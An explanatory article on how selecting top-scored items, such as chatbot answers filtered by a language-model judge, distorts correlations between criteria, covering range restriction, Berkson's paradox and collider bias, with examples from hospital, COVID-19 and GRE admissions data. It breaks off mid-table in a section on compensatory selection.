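# How selecting top-scored outputs distorts correlations between evaluation criteria

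## How selecting on a score changes correlations

A correlation describes how closely two measurements vary together across a set of items, so its value depends on which items are in the set. Keeping only the high-scoring items usually changes the correlation and sometimes turns it from positive to negative. Karl Pearson published formulas for this effect in 1903, in a paper on natural selection and the correlations between organs. The same problem has since come up wherever researchers study a filtered group, such as hospital patients, admitted students, published papers and, more recently, chatbot answers that a developer kept because they scored well.

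Suppose a developer collects 10,000 chatbot answers, and raters grade each one for accuracy and helpfulness. The full set of answers, before any selection, is the *pool*. Accuracy and helpfulness are *criteria*, qualities graded separately. Adding up an answer's grades, perhaps with different weights, gives its *composite score*. If the developer keeps the 1,000 answers with the highest composite scores, those 1,000 are the *selected set*. Developers often write their criteria and weights down in a *rubric*, and often leave the grading to a *judge*, a language model that scores answers. (A judge that checks rubric items one by one is also called a verifier.) The statistics are the same whether people or a language model grade the answers.

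The usual measure of association is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, one multiplies each answer's difference from the average accuracy by its difference from the average helpfulness, then averages these products over all the answers. The result is the covariance, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives r, which always lies between −1 and 1. A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average, and its square is the variance. The coefficient is easiest to interpret when the criteria are *standardized*, or rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r = 0.5 and a straight line describes the relationship, an answer one standard deviation above average on accuracy is, on average, half a standard deviation above average on helpfulness.

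Even when the same fraction of cases is kept, how far selection changes a correlation depends heavily on which score the cutoff applies to. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated 1,000 cases in which test scores A, B and C correlated 0.5 with one another. The correlation between A and B fell to 0.33 when they kept the top half of cases on A, to 0.42 when they kept the top half on C, and to 0.05 when they kept the top half on the sum of A and B.

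### A cutoff on one criterion

Take the simplest case. The developer sets a threshold on accuracy, keeps every answer above it and ignores helpfulness. Write X for accuracy and Y for helpfulness, both standardized, and v for the fraction of X's original variance that remains after the cut. In the pool,

Y = rX + e

where e is whatever part of helpfulness accuracy does not predict. Its variance is 1 − r². The cutoff applies only to X, so it changes neither the slope r nor the variance of e. It does shrink the variance of X, from 1 to v. The covariance of X and Y therefore falls from r to rv, and the variance of Y falls from 1 to 1 − r² + r²v. Dividing the covariance by the two new standard deviations gives the correlation in the selected set:

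r′ = r√v / √(1 − r² + r²v)

If scores are normally distributed, keeping the top 10% reduces the variance of the score used for selection to about 17% of its original value, and a correlation of 0.5 drops to about 0.23. Accuracy then accounts for about 5% of the variation in helpfulness in the selected set, down from 25% across the pool.

Statisticians call this *range restriction*, the change in a correlation when selection narrows the spread of a variable. One more point of accuracy still brings the same expected gain in helpfulness, and the unexplained scatter in helpfulness is as large as before, but the selected answers differ less in accuracy. This weakens the correlation, so a good measure can look useless to someone who sees only the top of the range.

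Under these assumptions, a cutoff on one criterion can weaken a correlation but cannot reverse it, and a correlation of zero stays at zero. Keeping the best and worst answers and discarding the middle makes v larger than 1, so by the same formula the correlation rises. A test set of obvious successes and obvious failures will therefore tend to make a judge look more reliable than it would on ordinary answers.

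### A cutoff on the sum

Selecting on a composite score can be more misleading, because it can create a correlation between criteria that are unrelated in the full pool. A well-known example comes from a 2020 textbook by Richard McElreath, and *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* reproduces it with code. McElreath starts from a common suspicion that the most newsworthy scientific studies are the least trustworthy. He imagines 200 grant proposals, each scored for newsworthiness and trustworthiness. The computer draws the two scores independently, so they have no systematic link across the 200 proposals. A panel adds the scores and funds the top 10%. Among the 20 funded proposals, the correlation between newsworthiness and trustworthiness is −0.77.

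McElreath explains that when proposals need a high total, "it is more common to score high on one item than on both." A proposal that isn't newsworthy can win funding only if it is exceptionally trustworthy, and vice versa. Proposals weak on both criteria would have offset this pattern, but the panel rejected them all. On a scatter plot, the full pool is a round cloud, and the cutoff is a diagonal line across its upper right. The funded proposals lie beyond that line, in a sliver that runs from upper left to lower right.

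A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let X and Y be two standardized criteria with correlation r in the pool, and let S = X + Y and D = X − Y.

- The variance of S is 2(1 + r), and the variance of D is 2(1 − r).
- The covariance of S and D is the variance of X minus the variance of Y, which is 1 − 1 = 0. If the scores are jointly normal, zero covariance means that S and D are fully independent.
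- A cutoff on S therefore leaves D alone. It reduces the variance of S to 2(1 + r)v, where v is now the fraction of the *sum's* variance that remains.
- Since X = (S + D)/2 and Y = (S − D)/2, the covariance of X and Y is a quarter of the variance of S minus the variance of D. The variance of X, and likewise of Y, is a quarter of the two variances added together.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

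r′ = ((1 + r)v − (1 − r)) / ((1 + r)v + (1 − r))

When two criteria are positively correlated, their sum varies more than their difference, because some answers are good on both and others are bad on both. Selecting on the sum removes most of the variation in the sum but none of the variation in the difference. The table gives the results for normally distributed scores.

| Share of pool kept | v | Cutoff on X alone, r = 0.5 in pool | Cutoff on X + Y, r = 0 in pool | Cutoff on X + Y, r = 0.5 in pool |
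|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.82 | −0.55 |

McElreath's −0.77 is close to the theoretical −0.71, and with only 20 funded proposals a gap of that size is ordinary sampling error. The simulations by Sackett and colleagues match the 50% row: they obtained 0.05 from a starting value of 0.5, and −0.47 from a starting value of zero. (Their appendix also prints −0.148 for a 30% cutoff and a starting value of 0.5. That looks like a slip, since the formula and inputs given there yield about −0.11.)

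The correlation becomes negative when v falls below (1 − r)/(1 + r). For r = 0.5 this threshold is one third, and v falls below it when the cutoff keeps fewer than about 44% of the items. Weaker correlations disappear under much milder selection. At r = 0.25, discarding the bottom fifth of the pool is enough to remove the correlation. In a script posted under his GitHub username, rmcelreath (2017), McElreath simulated 500 papers whose rigor and innovation correlate at 0.25, of which a journal accepts the top 10%. By the formula, the expected correlation among the accepted papers is about −0.56. Two criteria that correlate at 0.8 stay positively correlated until the cutoff keeps only about the top 2%.

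The average selected item is still strong on both criteria. When the two criteria are independent and equally weighted and the cutoff keeps the top 10%, it lies about 1.24 standard deviations above the pool's average on each. The trade-off appears only in comparisons between selected items.

Real composites rarely give two criteria exactly equal weight, and they often contain more than two. A more general formula, from the appendix by Sackett and colleagues, covers these cases. If a is the correlation of the first criterion with the selection score, b that of the second, and v the remaining fraction of the selection score's variance, then

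r′ = (r − ab(1 − v)) / √((1 − a²(1 − v))(1 − b²(1 − v)))

Setting a = 1 and b = r gives the formula for a cutoff on one criterion, and setting a = b = √((1 + r)/2) gives the formula for a cutoff on the sum. The product ab drives the distortion. It is large when both criteria are part of the selection score, because each then correlates strongly with the total.

Selecting on a weighted sum of two criteria lowers their correlation most when the weights are equal. In the simulations, a cutoff on A + B that kept half the cases lowered the correlation from 0.5 to 0.05. A cutoff on 3A + B lowered it to 0.13, one on 10A + B to 0.25, and one on A alone to 0.33. A criterion's effective weight also depends on how widely its grades vary. If raters spread their accuracy grades widely and give nearly every answer the same grade for helpfulness, accuracy dominates the sum even though the rubric weights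 the two equally.

The more criteria a score combines, the less selection changes the correlation between any two of them. For k independent criteria with equal weight, the general formula reduces to −(1 − v)/(k − 1 + v). In the top 10%, that is −0.71 for two criteria, −0.20 for five and −0.09 for ten. With a long rubric, nearly all pairs of items may therefore have slightly negative correlations, with no strongly negative pair. The effect also shrinks when the selection score is only loosely related to the ratings analyzed afterwards. Suppose a judge picks the top 10% by its own impression, which correlates 0.5 with human ratings of accuracy and 0.5 with those of helpfulness. If the two human ratings are independent in the pool, their correlation among the picks will be about −0.26.

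Sackett and colleagues looked for this effect in real data, using 62 studies that reported correlations between job applicants' or employees' cognitive ability and their interview ratings. The correlation averaged 0.19 where employers could not have selected on a sum of the two, and 0.13 where they had used both measures or might have. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it provides only modest support because it is much smaller than in the simulations and the studies may differ in other respects. Seven of the 62 studies gave too little information to tell whether the employer had used both measures, which may also obscure the difference.

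### Common causes and common effects

The algebra gives the size of the effect for one family of distributions, but a causal graph shows why the effect occurs much more widely. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) uses income, diet, exercise and body weight to explain the two most important patterns. Arrows run from income to both diet and exercise because income influences both. This makes income a *confounder*. It makes diet and exercise look related even if neither affects the other, and the link disappears among people with the same income. Arrows also run from diet and exercise to weight, which makes weight a *collider*. Diet and exercise may be unrelated in general but become related among people of the same weight. For example, a person of average weight who eats very badly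 probably exercises a lot.

For the chatbot answers, arrows run from accuracy and helpfulness to "selected", because whether the developer keeps an answer is a common effect of the two criteria. Looking only at the kept answers fixes the value of that effect, which statisticians call conditioning on it. Information about one cause then becomes information about the other. If a kept answer is inaccurate, it is probably very helpful, since it still passed the cutoff. Before selection, an answer's inaccuracy gave no such information about its helpfulness.

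Two coins and a bell make the same point without any formulas. In an example from Gage, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Correction*, a bell rings whenever at least one of two coins lands heads. The tosses are independent. Somebody who hears the bell and sees tails on the first coin, however, knows for certain that the second shows heads. Price and Wharton (2025), in *Taming Entanglement*, work through the numbers for an equivalent case. Four outcomes are equally likely, and discarding double tails leaves three. Each coin then shows heads two thirds of the time, but both show heads only one third of the time, less than the four ninths that independence would require. The correlation between the coins is −0.5. (The sign is easy to get wrong: Gage and colleagues published their notice to correct it in a figure they had printed earlier.)

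*Collider bias* is an association created or altered by conditioning on a common effect, called a collider. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2016) lists several other names for it, including selection bias, endogenous selection bias and M-bias, and applies the term both to looking at a subset and to adjusting for the collider in a regression. An analyst can therefore introduce collider bias without discarding any answers, just by asking how helpfulness depends on accuracy while controlling for overall score. If the overall score is exactly the sum of the two, the result is a perfect negative relationship whatever the data, because at a fixed total one criterion can rise only if the other falls by the same amount.

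When selection makes unrelated traits look associated, the effect is usually called *Berkson's paradox*, after the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it for hospital patients in 1946. The geneticist Sewall Wright had made the point in his 1921 paper "Correlation and causation", so people sometimes give him priority. But Price and Wharton trace the idea to a 1911 newspaper article on alcoholism and heredity by the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou.

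A correlation of this kind accurately describes the selected set, but it is a mistake to read it as describing the pool or predicting what would happen if somebody changed one of the traits. Price and Wharton illustrate the second error with an imaginary college that admits students for intellectual or athletic ability. Holly, an admitted student, gets top grades and cannot catch a ball. If she had been less clever, she would have been rejected, not more athletic. Similarly, a negative correlation between accuracy and helpfulness among top-scored answers is no evidence that making an answer more accurate would make it less helpful.

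### A separate minimum on each criterion

Suppose the developer instead requires at least a 7 for accuracy and at least a 7 for helpfulness. If the two criteria are independent in the pool, they remain independent among the selected answers. The probability that an answer meets both minimums is the product of the probabilities of meeting each. The joint distribution of the selected answers' grades is therefore the product of the distribution of accuracy given that it is at least 7 and the distribution of helpfulness given that it is at least 7. Knowing that a selected answer scored only 7 for accuracy gives no further information about its helpfulness, because the answer did not need a higher helpfulness grade to compensate.

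This is consistent with the causal graph, which shows only that conditioning on a common effect, here selection, *can* link its causes. Whether it does, and how strongly, depends on how the causes combine. Independent criteria stay independent if the probability of selection is one factor that depends only on accuracy times another that depends only on helpfulness. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the condition is equivalent to the two criteria not interacting on the logarithmic scale. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) reports that, in simulations with yes-or-no exposures, the size of the bias rose linearly with the strength of the interaction. A cutoff on the sum of the two criteria creates a strong interaction of this kind, because the helpfulness an answer needs depends on how accurate it is.

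Even when accuracy and helpfulness have separate minimums, an analyst who studies only the rejected answers will find the two criteria linked. A rejected answer that met the minimum for accuracy must have failed on helpfulness, or the developer would have kept it.

When each criterion has its own cutoff, criteria that were already correlated lose some of their correlation through ordinary range restriction. Sackett and colleagues simulated this by removing the bottom quarter of cases on A and then the bottom third of the remainder on B, which left half the pool. The correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.35. Selecting the same number of cases on the sum of A and B reduced it to 0.05. Both procedures use both scores and keep the same number of cases, so a report that a team "selected on accuracy and helpfulness" omits the most important detail, which is whether the team applied separate cutoffs or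 summed the scores.

### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a correlation also changes with the set of data, but the change comes from merging or splitting groups and doesn't require discarding any data. Glymour takes the standard example from a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones and 73.0% of large ones, against 86.7% and 68.8% for a less invasive procedure. With all patients together, the less invasive procedure led by 82.6% to 78.0%, because doctors had tended to use it on small stones, which are easier to clear. Stone size is a confounder, so splitting the data by it removes a misleading comparison, whereas splitting by a collider creates one. Prompt difficulty can have a similar effect in chatbot data. If answers to easy prompts tend to be both accurate and helpful, and answers to hard prompts tend to be neither, the two criteria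 may correlate strongly across all answers even if the *within-prompt correlation*, the one among different answers to the same prompt, is zero. Some writers, including Price and Wharton, define Simpson's paradox broadly enough to cover Berkson's as well, but the remedies differ because an analyst should usually condition on a confounder and should avoid conditioning on a collider.

### What the formulas assume

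The formula for a cutoff on one criterion assumes a straight-line relationship with constant scatter around the line. It requires normal distributions only to convert "top 10%" into a value for v. Suppose helpfulness rises with accuracy only up to some level, because users no longer notice the difference beyond it. The correlation among the most accurate answers will then be near zero, well below what the formula predicts, because the relationship is absent there, not because the range is restricted. If the scatter is smaller among accurate answers, the correlation will be higher than predicted.

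Normality matters more for a cutoff on the sum. When scores are normal, selecting on the sum doesn't change the spread of the difference. With other distributions, selection generally still makes independent criteria correlated, but the size of the correlation can be quite different. For example, if two independent criteria are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest possible grade, a cutoff on their sum that keeps half the pool or less leaves a triangle in the corner of the scatter plot. The correlation within that triangle is exactly −0.5, however strict the cutoff is, while for normal scores it would be stronger than −0.8 in the top 1%.

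Setting a separate minimum for each criterion leaves their correlation at zero if the criteria are independent, but zero correlation in the full pool doesn't guarantee this. A positive relationship among poor answers can cancel a negative one among good answers, and keeping only the good answers then reveals the negative relationship.

Ratings on short scales are an especially common kind of non-normal score. Suppose raters give whole-number grades from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for helpfulness, and every combination is equally likely. A minimum total of 9 keeps three of the 25 combinations, or 12% of the answers: a 5 and a 4, a 4 and a 5, and two 5s. The correlation among these answers is −0.5, whereas the formula for normal scores would give about −0.70. Raising the minimum to 10 leaves only answers with two 5s, so neither criterion varies and the correlation is undefined.

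## Berkson's hospital patients

In the 1940s some doctors treated diabetes by removing the gallbladder, because they believed gallbladder disease and diabetes were related. A researcher might try to test this belief with hospital records, by comparing how often gallbladder disease occurred in diabetic patients and in patients who had come in for something else. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, argued that such a comparison can produce an association that is absent from the general population. The pool is the general population, and the selected set is the hospital's patients. Either disease can bring a person to hospital, so admission is a common effect of the two.

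### The table before and after admission

In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey works through a simplified version of Berkson's example. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have gallbladder disease. The diseases are independent, so 300 people have both. A person with one of the diseases has a 5% chance of entering hospital, and a person with neither has a 1% chance.

Somebody with both diseases can be admitted for either one. If diabetes leads to admission with probability a and gallbladder disease independently does so with probability b, the chance that neither does is (1 − a)(1 − b). The chance of admission is therefore 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% when a and b are both 5%.

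| | People in the population | Chance of admission | Expected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 300 | 9.75% | 29 |
| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 5% | 485 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 29,700 | 5% | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 1% | 9,603 |

In the population, 3% of both diabetics and non-diabetics have gallbladder disease. In the hospital, 5.7% of diabetics and 13.4% of other patients have it. A doctor who saw only hospital patients might conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

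Gallbladder disease is overrepresented in both groups, but by different amounts. It multiplies a non-diabetic's chance of admission by five, from 1% to 5%. A diabetic already has a 5% chance, and gallbladder disease nearly doubles it.

Epidemiologists usually measure this kind of association with the *odds ratio*, which is the number of people with both conditions times the number with neither, divided by the product of the two numbers with only one condition. A value of 1 means no association. Here admission lowers the odds ratio from 1 to 0.39. The correlation coefficient falls only from 0 to about −0.05, because when yes-or-no traits are this rare, it stays close to zero even if the odds differ greatly.

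### The choice of comparison group

Downey compares diabetics with all other patients, whereas Berkson's control group included only patients with refractive errors, such as short sight. Kraus pointed out in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic* (1954) that a spurious result is especially likely when diabetes and refractive errors differ widely in how often they bring people to hospital.

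To show why, the rows below repeat the arithmetic with Downey's figures for diabetes and gallbladder disease, but give the control condition its own chance of leading to admission. In every row, 5.7% of the hospital's diabetics have gallbladder disease, and the two diseases are unrelated in the population.

| Comparison group, without diabetes | Share with gallbladder disease | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
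| General population | 3.0% | 1.95 |
| Patients with a condition that leads to admission in 20% of cases | 3.6% | 1.63 |
| Patients with a condition that leads to admission in 5% of cases | 5.7% | 1.00 |
| Patients with a condition that leads to admission in 1% of cases | 15.5% | 0.33 |
| All other patients | 13.4% | 0.39 |

So the same diabetics can seem unusually prone to gallbladder disease or unusually free of it. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* (1986) reaches the same conclusions algebraically. With hospital cases, controls from the community push the odds ratio up, and controls from among all the other patients push it down. Controls with one specific condition can push it either way. (Its abstract seems to have swapped the symbols for two of the admission rates, but the results make sense only on this reading.)

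Something similar happened in a real study of malaria and salmonella. There is evidence that malaria makes children more vulnerable to salmonella infection. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a 2016 study by Krumkamp and colleagues that tested this link in hospital patients. When they compared children who had salmonella with children who did not, malaria looked protective, with an odds ratio of 0.4. When the controls were children with a different bacterial infection, malaria looked like a risk factor, with an odds ratio of 1.9. A likely reason for the difference is that many of the controls in the first comparison were in hospital because of malaria.

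### How the two diseases combine

The direction also depends on how having both diseases affects admission. Each cell of the hospital table is a population count multiplied by a chance of admission, so

odds ratio in hospital = odds ratio in population × (chance with both × chance with neither) / (chance with diabetes only × chance with gallbladder disease only)

Suppose that other causes bring anyone to hospital with probability c, and that all three routes operate independently. Multiplying out shows that the fraction's numerator is smaller than its denominator by ab(1 − c). Berkson's admission rule therefore lowers the odds ratio when the comparison group is all other patients, unless a or b is zero or c is 1.

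Changing only the chance of admission for people with both diseases can remove the spurious association. If each disease multiplies the 1% baseline by five, a person with both has a 25% chance. The hospital then expects 75 patients with both diseases instead of 29, and 13.4% of its diabetic patients have gallbladder disease, the same as among its other patients, so the odds ratio is 1. This is the condition of no interaction on the logarithmic scale from the previous section. If the population did contain a real association, its odds ratio would also stay the same under this rule, although the percentages and the correlation coefficient would still change. Without a real association, a 40% chance of admission for people with both diseases would raise the odds ratio to 1.6.

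Such a reversal can happen in an ordinary hospital. If a complication strikes half of the people with both diseases and always sends them to hospital, their overall chance of admission becomes 55%, and the odds ratio is 2.2. *Beyond Berkson* (Peijnenburg, 2025) analyzes the general case and finds that adding a third disease can turn Berkson's negative correlation positive. This cannot happen if the third disease is independent of the first, of the second, and of having at least one of them. Meeting only two of these conditions does not rule it out.

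### How much did it matter?

When Kraus wrote, much of the evidence against cigarettes came from comparing lung cancer patients with other hospital patients. He accepted Berkson's argument for pairs of diseases but worried that it had made people too suspicious of hospital data. He argued that smoking does not itself send anyone to hospital, so a smoker with lung cancer has the same chance of admission as a non-smoker with the same disease. This sets b to zero in the formula, which removes the distortion.

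Kraus illustrated the point with a population in which 60% of people smoke and smoking is unrelated to lung cancer. Half of the lung cancer cases are in hospital, along with 0.5% of everyone else. Despite this hundredfold difference in admission rates, 60% of the lung cancer patients and 60% of the controls smoke, just as in the population.

Kraus showed that hospital data can hide a real link between smoking and lung cancer if smoking also causes some of the diseases in the control group. In his example, 80% of lung cancer cases smoke, against 60% of other people, but 80.8% of the hospital controls smoke too, so the association disappears. Because this bias hides a link, Kraus concluded that the repeated finding of more smokers among lung cancer patients was evidence of a true one. This is a good argument, though it depends on his assumption that smoking protects against none of the control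 diseases.

For decades there was little evidence that Berkson's bias occurred in practice. In *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979), the epidemiologist David Sackett (not the Sackett of the 2007 simulations) quotes a 1974 review in which Sartwell observed that its practical importance "has not been established". Sackett and his colleagues then looked for the bias in household interviews with random samples of the general population. The interviewers had asked about recent hospital stays as well as illnesses, so the researchers could calculate the same odds ratio for everyone interviewed and for those who had been in hospital in the previous six months.

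Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and joints were practically unrelated among all 2,784 people, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among the 257 who had been in hospital, the odds ratio was 4.06. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, it fell from 1.89 among all the people to 0.37 among those who had been in hospital.

These figures are based on very few people, although they are often cited as proof that the bias is real. Only five of the hospital patients had both respiratory and bone or joint disease, and only one had both fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease. Approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the printed counts, are 1.3 to 12 for the respiratory odds ratio of 4.06 and 0.05 to 2.8 for the fatigue odds ratio of 0.37. The second interval includes the population value of 1.89, so the fatigue example could be chance, but the respiratory example is fair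 evidence of a distortion.

The respiratory example also doesn't fit well with Berkson's admission rule. About 7% of people with only respiratory disease had been in hospital, 10% of those with only bone or joint disease, and 9% of those with neither. If the diseases acted independently, one or two of the 17 people with both should have been in hospital, but five had been. Kraus had called the rule untested, and *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* suggests that it might fail because a doctor who sees two conditions together may decide differently about admission than either condition alone would suggest. The paper also suggests that such decisions might matter more than the probabilities Berkson described.

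Later writers mostly tried to identify when the bias is small enough to ignore. Walter (1980), in *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies*, found that it may be negligible if the risk factor is not a direct cause of hospitalization, which supports Kraus, or if no patient belongs to both the case group and the control group. Separate groups are not always enough, since none of the comparison groups in the table above contains a diabetic and most of the odds ratios are still wrong. Drawing both cases and controls from the community avoids the problem but loses the convenience of hospital records. Snoep and colleagues, in a 2014 commentary in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, judged that the fallacy had probably had very limited effect on epidemiological findings. That is plausible for the habits and exposures that epidemiologists most often study, as long as people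 enter the data because they are ill.

### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, people entered COVID-19 datasets because they got a test, went to hospital or volunteered information through an app. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) argued in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that all three routes distorted the apparent risk factors. They described a simplified version of British testing before late April 2020, in which only frontline health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care were tested. Health workers would then have milder symptoms on average than the other people tested, even if their work exposed them to more severe disease. Occupation, one of the characteristics that Kraus had considered safe to study in hospital data, is therefore not safe to study when it determines who gets a test.

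Their most detailed example concerns ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood-pressure drugs. In an early dataset from a British symptom-tracking app, the odds ratio for taking these drugs and having COVID-19, judged from self-reported symptoms, was above 4. In a later and larger dataset from the same app, it was about 2 after adjusting for age, sex, body mass index, diabetes and heart disease. Among users who had taken a COVID-19 test, the drugs looked mildly protective.

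Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation. People on these drugs may have been more worried about their health and so more likely to use the app, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to keep reporting. The app's researchers calculated that such selection could account for the whole association. Selection is therefore a credible explanation but not a proven one, and part of the reversal may have come from the switch from reported symptoms to test results.

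More direct evidence that testing was selective comes from UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million volunteers, of whom 1,410 had COVID-19 test data at the time. Griffith and colleagues checked 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested. These included medication, air pollution, blood pressure, income-related measures and ancestry. Any of the 811 could show a false association with infection among the tested, but how many did is unknown, because that depends on how each one combined with infection to affect testing. Analysts can sometimes correct for selection by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of people, but here they would have needed the infection status of untested people.

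The same paper uses the odds-ratio formula to examine a reported protective effect of smoking. Smokers made up 5% of the patient sample, compared with 27% of the population. Griffith and colleagues assumed that smoking had no effect on infection and tried many combinations of selection effects. In 40% of these combinations, selection produced at least a twofold false association in one direction or the other. That figure is a share of the combinations they chose to try, not the probability that the smoking result was false. They also set the effect of smoking on selection to 0.22, the difference between the two percentages, but the formula requires a difference between two chances of entering the sample. Their results still show that moderate selection can create large associations of either sign.

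In *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19*, Millard, Fernández-Sanlés and colleagues (2022) found that education was associated with selection in opposite directions in two British cohorts during the same spring. More-educated people were more likely to have infection data in the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which collected it by questionnaire, but less likely to have it in UK Biobank, where it came from tests and death certificates.

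Millard and colleagues simulated how body mass index and infection interact in their effect on selection. On the logarithmic scale, they considered an interaction of 0.053 plausible for the Avon study and −0.162 for UK Biobank. If body mass index had no effect on infection, comparing infected with uninfected participants would therefore give an odds ratio of about 1.05 in the Avon study and 0.85 in UK Biobank.

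To tell which way each cohort's result was off, a researcher has to know how the two traits jointly affect entry, not just that both cohorts were selective. This usually takes data on the people who were left out. In a 1946 passage that David Sackett quotes, Berkson wrote that he saw no ready way to correct a hospital correlation without collecting data that would answer the original question by themselves.

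## Admission tests that seem not to predict success

A university that wants to know whether its admission test works has much the same problem as a researcher with only hospital records, because it can see how its own students did but not how the rejected applicants would have done. The best-documented case is the dispute over the GRE (Graduate Record Examinations), which many American universities have used to select graduate students. The GRE General Test has quantitative, verbal and writing sections, and some subjects, including physics, have their own test. Several studies since 2017 have found that GRE scores hardly predict which doctoral students will finish. The pool is everyone who applied, and the selected set is the students whom a committee admitted, partly because of the scores that the researchers later examined.

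### Two studies of admitted students

*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 495 students who entered Vanderbilt University's biomedical program between 2003 and 2011. None of the three GRE General Test scores predicted who would pass the qualifying exam, complete the doctorate, finish sooner, publish more first-author papers or win a fellowship. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the quantitative section were no more or less likely to complete the doctorate (95% confidence interval from 4 percentage points lower to 3 points higher). The scores did predict performance in coursework, and the same difference in quantitative score went with first-semester grades 0.29 standard deviations higher, or 0.16 after adjustment for the other test scores, undergraduate grades and background.

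In *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) studied 3,962 students who entered 24 physics doctoral programs between 2000 and 2010. They estimated how undergraduate grades and each GRE score related to the odds of finishing, holding the others constant, in separate analyses of all students, Americans, American women and American men. Grades predicted completion in all four analyses, the quantitative score in two, and the verbal and physics scores in none. Among Americans, students at the 90th percentile of the physics test were only 7% more likely to finish than students at the 10th.

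These programs had used the scores to choose their students. Vanderbilt had no minimum, but an applicant with low scores had to excel in another part of the application. Miller and colleagues report that about a quarter of physics programs stated a minimum GRE score and that up to 40% may have applied one in practice. *Investigating institutional influence on graduate program admissions* (2020) cites a study that predicted admission to physics programs with 75% accuracy from undergraduate grades and physics scores alone.

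Moneta-Koehler and colleagues acknowledged that they had no outcomes for people who never enrolled. They had to assume that the scores would have predicted success as well among those people as among enrolled students. If selection changes correlations, there is little reason to expect this.

### Program rank as a collider

Miller and colleagues sorted the physics programs into three tiers by rank and controlled for tier. The physicist Michael Weissman objected in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) that this introduced collider bias. High scores help a student get into a highly ranked program, but so do research experience, strong letters and other advantages that the dataset did not record. If two students are in the same tier, the one with a much lower score probably has more of the unrecorded advantages. If those advantages also help students finish their Ph.D.s,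 comparing students within tiers makes the score look less useful than it is.

*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017), published before the dispute, simulated students whose performance depended equally on a GRE score and research experience. Small admitted the top 23% and split them into an upper and a lower tier. Each measure correlated less with performance among admitted students than among all students, and even less within either tier.

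Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria"* that ignoring rank would also be misleading. They made the fair point that highly ranked programs may fund and mentor their students differently, so an analysis without rank could attribute the effects of better support to the GRE. Because rank may be at once a collider, a step between a good score and a degree, and a sign of the program's resources, neither including it nor leaving it out gives an unbiased estimate of the GRE's effect.

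Their main evidence against collider bias is weaker. They fitted a new model without tiers and got almost the same slope for the physics score, 0.0058 (standard error 0.0031), compared with 0.005 (standard error 0.003) before. But the new model measured each student's score relative to their program's average and gave every program its own baseline completion rate, so it compared students within single programs. This conditions on admission more finely than the three tiers did, so a similar slope cannot show that the bias was absent.

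Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2021), in *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA*, give a better answer by reanalyzing the records of 1,955 American students from the same data. They treated rank as a step between admission and completion instead of controlling for it. The physics score predicted graduate grades slightly but still did not significantly predict completion. But all these students had been admitted somewhere, so the reanalysis does not remove the effect of the original selection.

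Weissman also criticized the paper for treating a result that was not statistically significant as evidence of no effect. The physics test's slope in the authors' reply has a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.012, so an advantage of 50 percentile points on that test could make no difference to the odds of finishing or raise them by about 80%. The physics and quantitative scores also correlate at 0.55 in this sample, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. Weissman put their combined effect at 4.5 standard errors from zero, and a rough calculation from the published coefficients gives about the same result. The effect is real but modest. Students at the sample's 75th percentile on both tests have odds of finishing about 30% higher than students at its 25th percentile on both.

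### Compensatory selection

Height helps in basketball, but *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) found no significant correlation between height and points scored among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season. It also found none between height and Win Shares, a measure of a player's overall contribution. The players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches, and the correlation was also missing within each position (guards, forwards and centers). A team may sign a very tall player mainly for his height, but a short player has to be exceptional at most other things to reach the league.

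Huber and colleagues call this *compensatory selection*, because strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. A cutoff on a composite score is the simplest example. To test its effect on an admission test, they simulated 10 million applicants, each with four independent traits. Each trait gives a probability that the applicant has enough of it to finish the degree, and the applicant's chance of finishing is the product of the four probabilities. An applicant with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has a 52% chance.

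The simulated committee sees only a test score, grades, letters and a personal statement, which measure the traits with a lot of random error. It admits the 10% of applicants with the highest total. If it admitted everyone, about a third would finish.

| The test in the simulation | Correlation with completion among those admitted | Share finishing, test used | Share finishing, test dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
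| Random numbers | Strongly negative | 52.0% | 55.1% |
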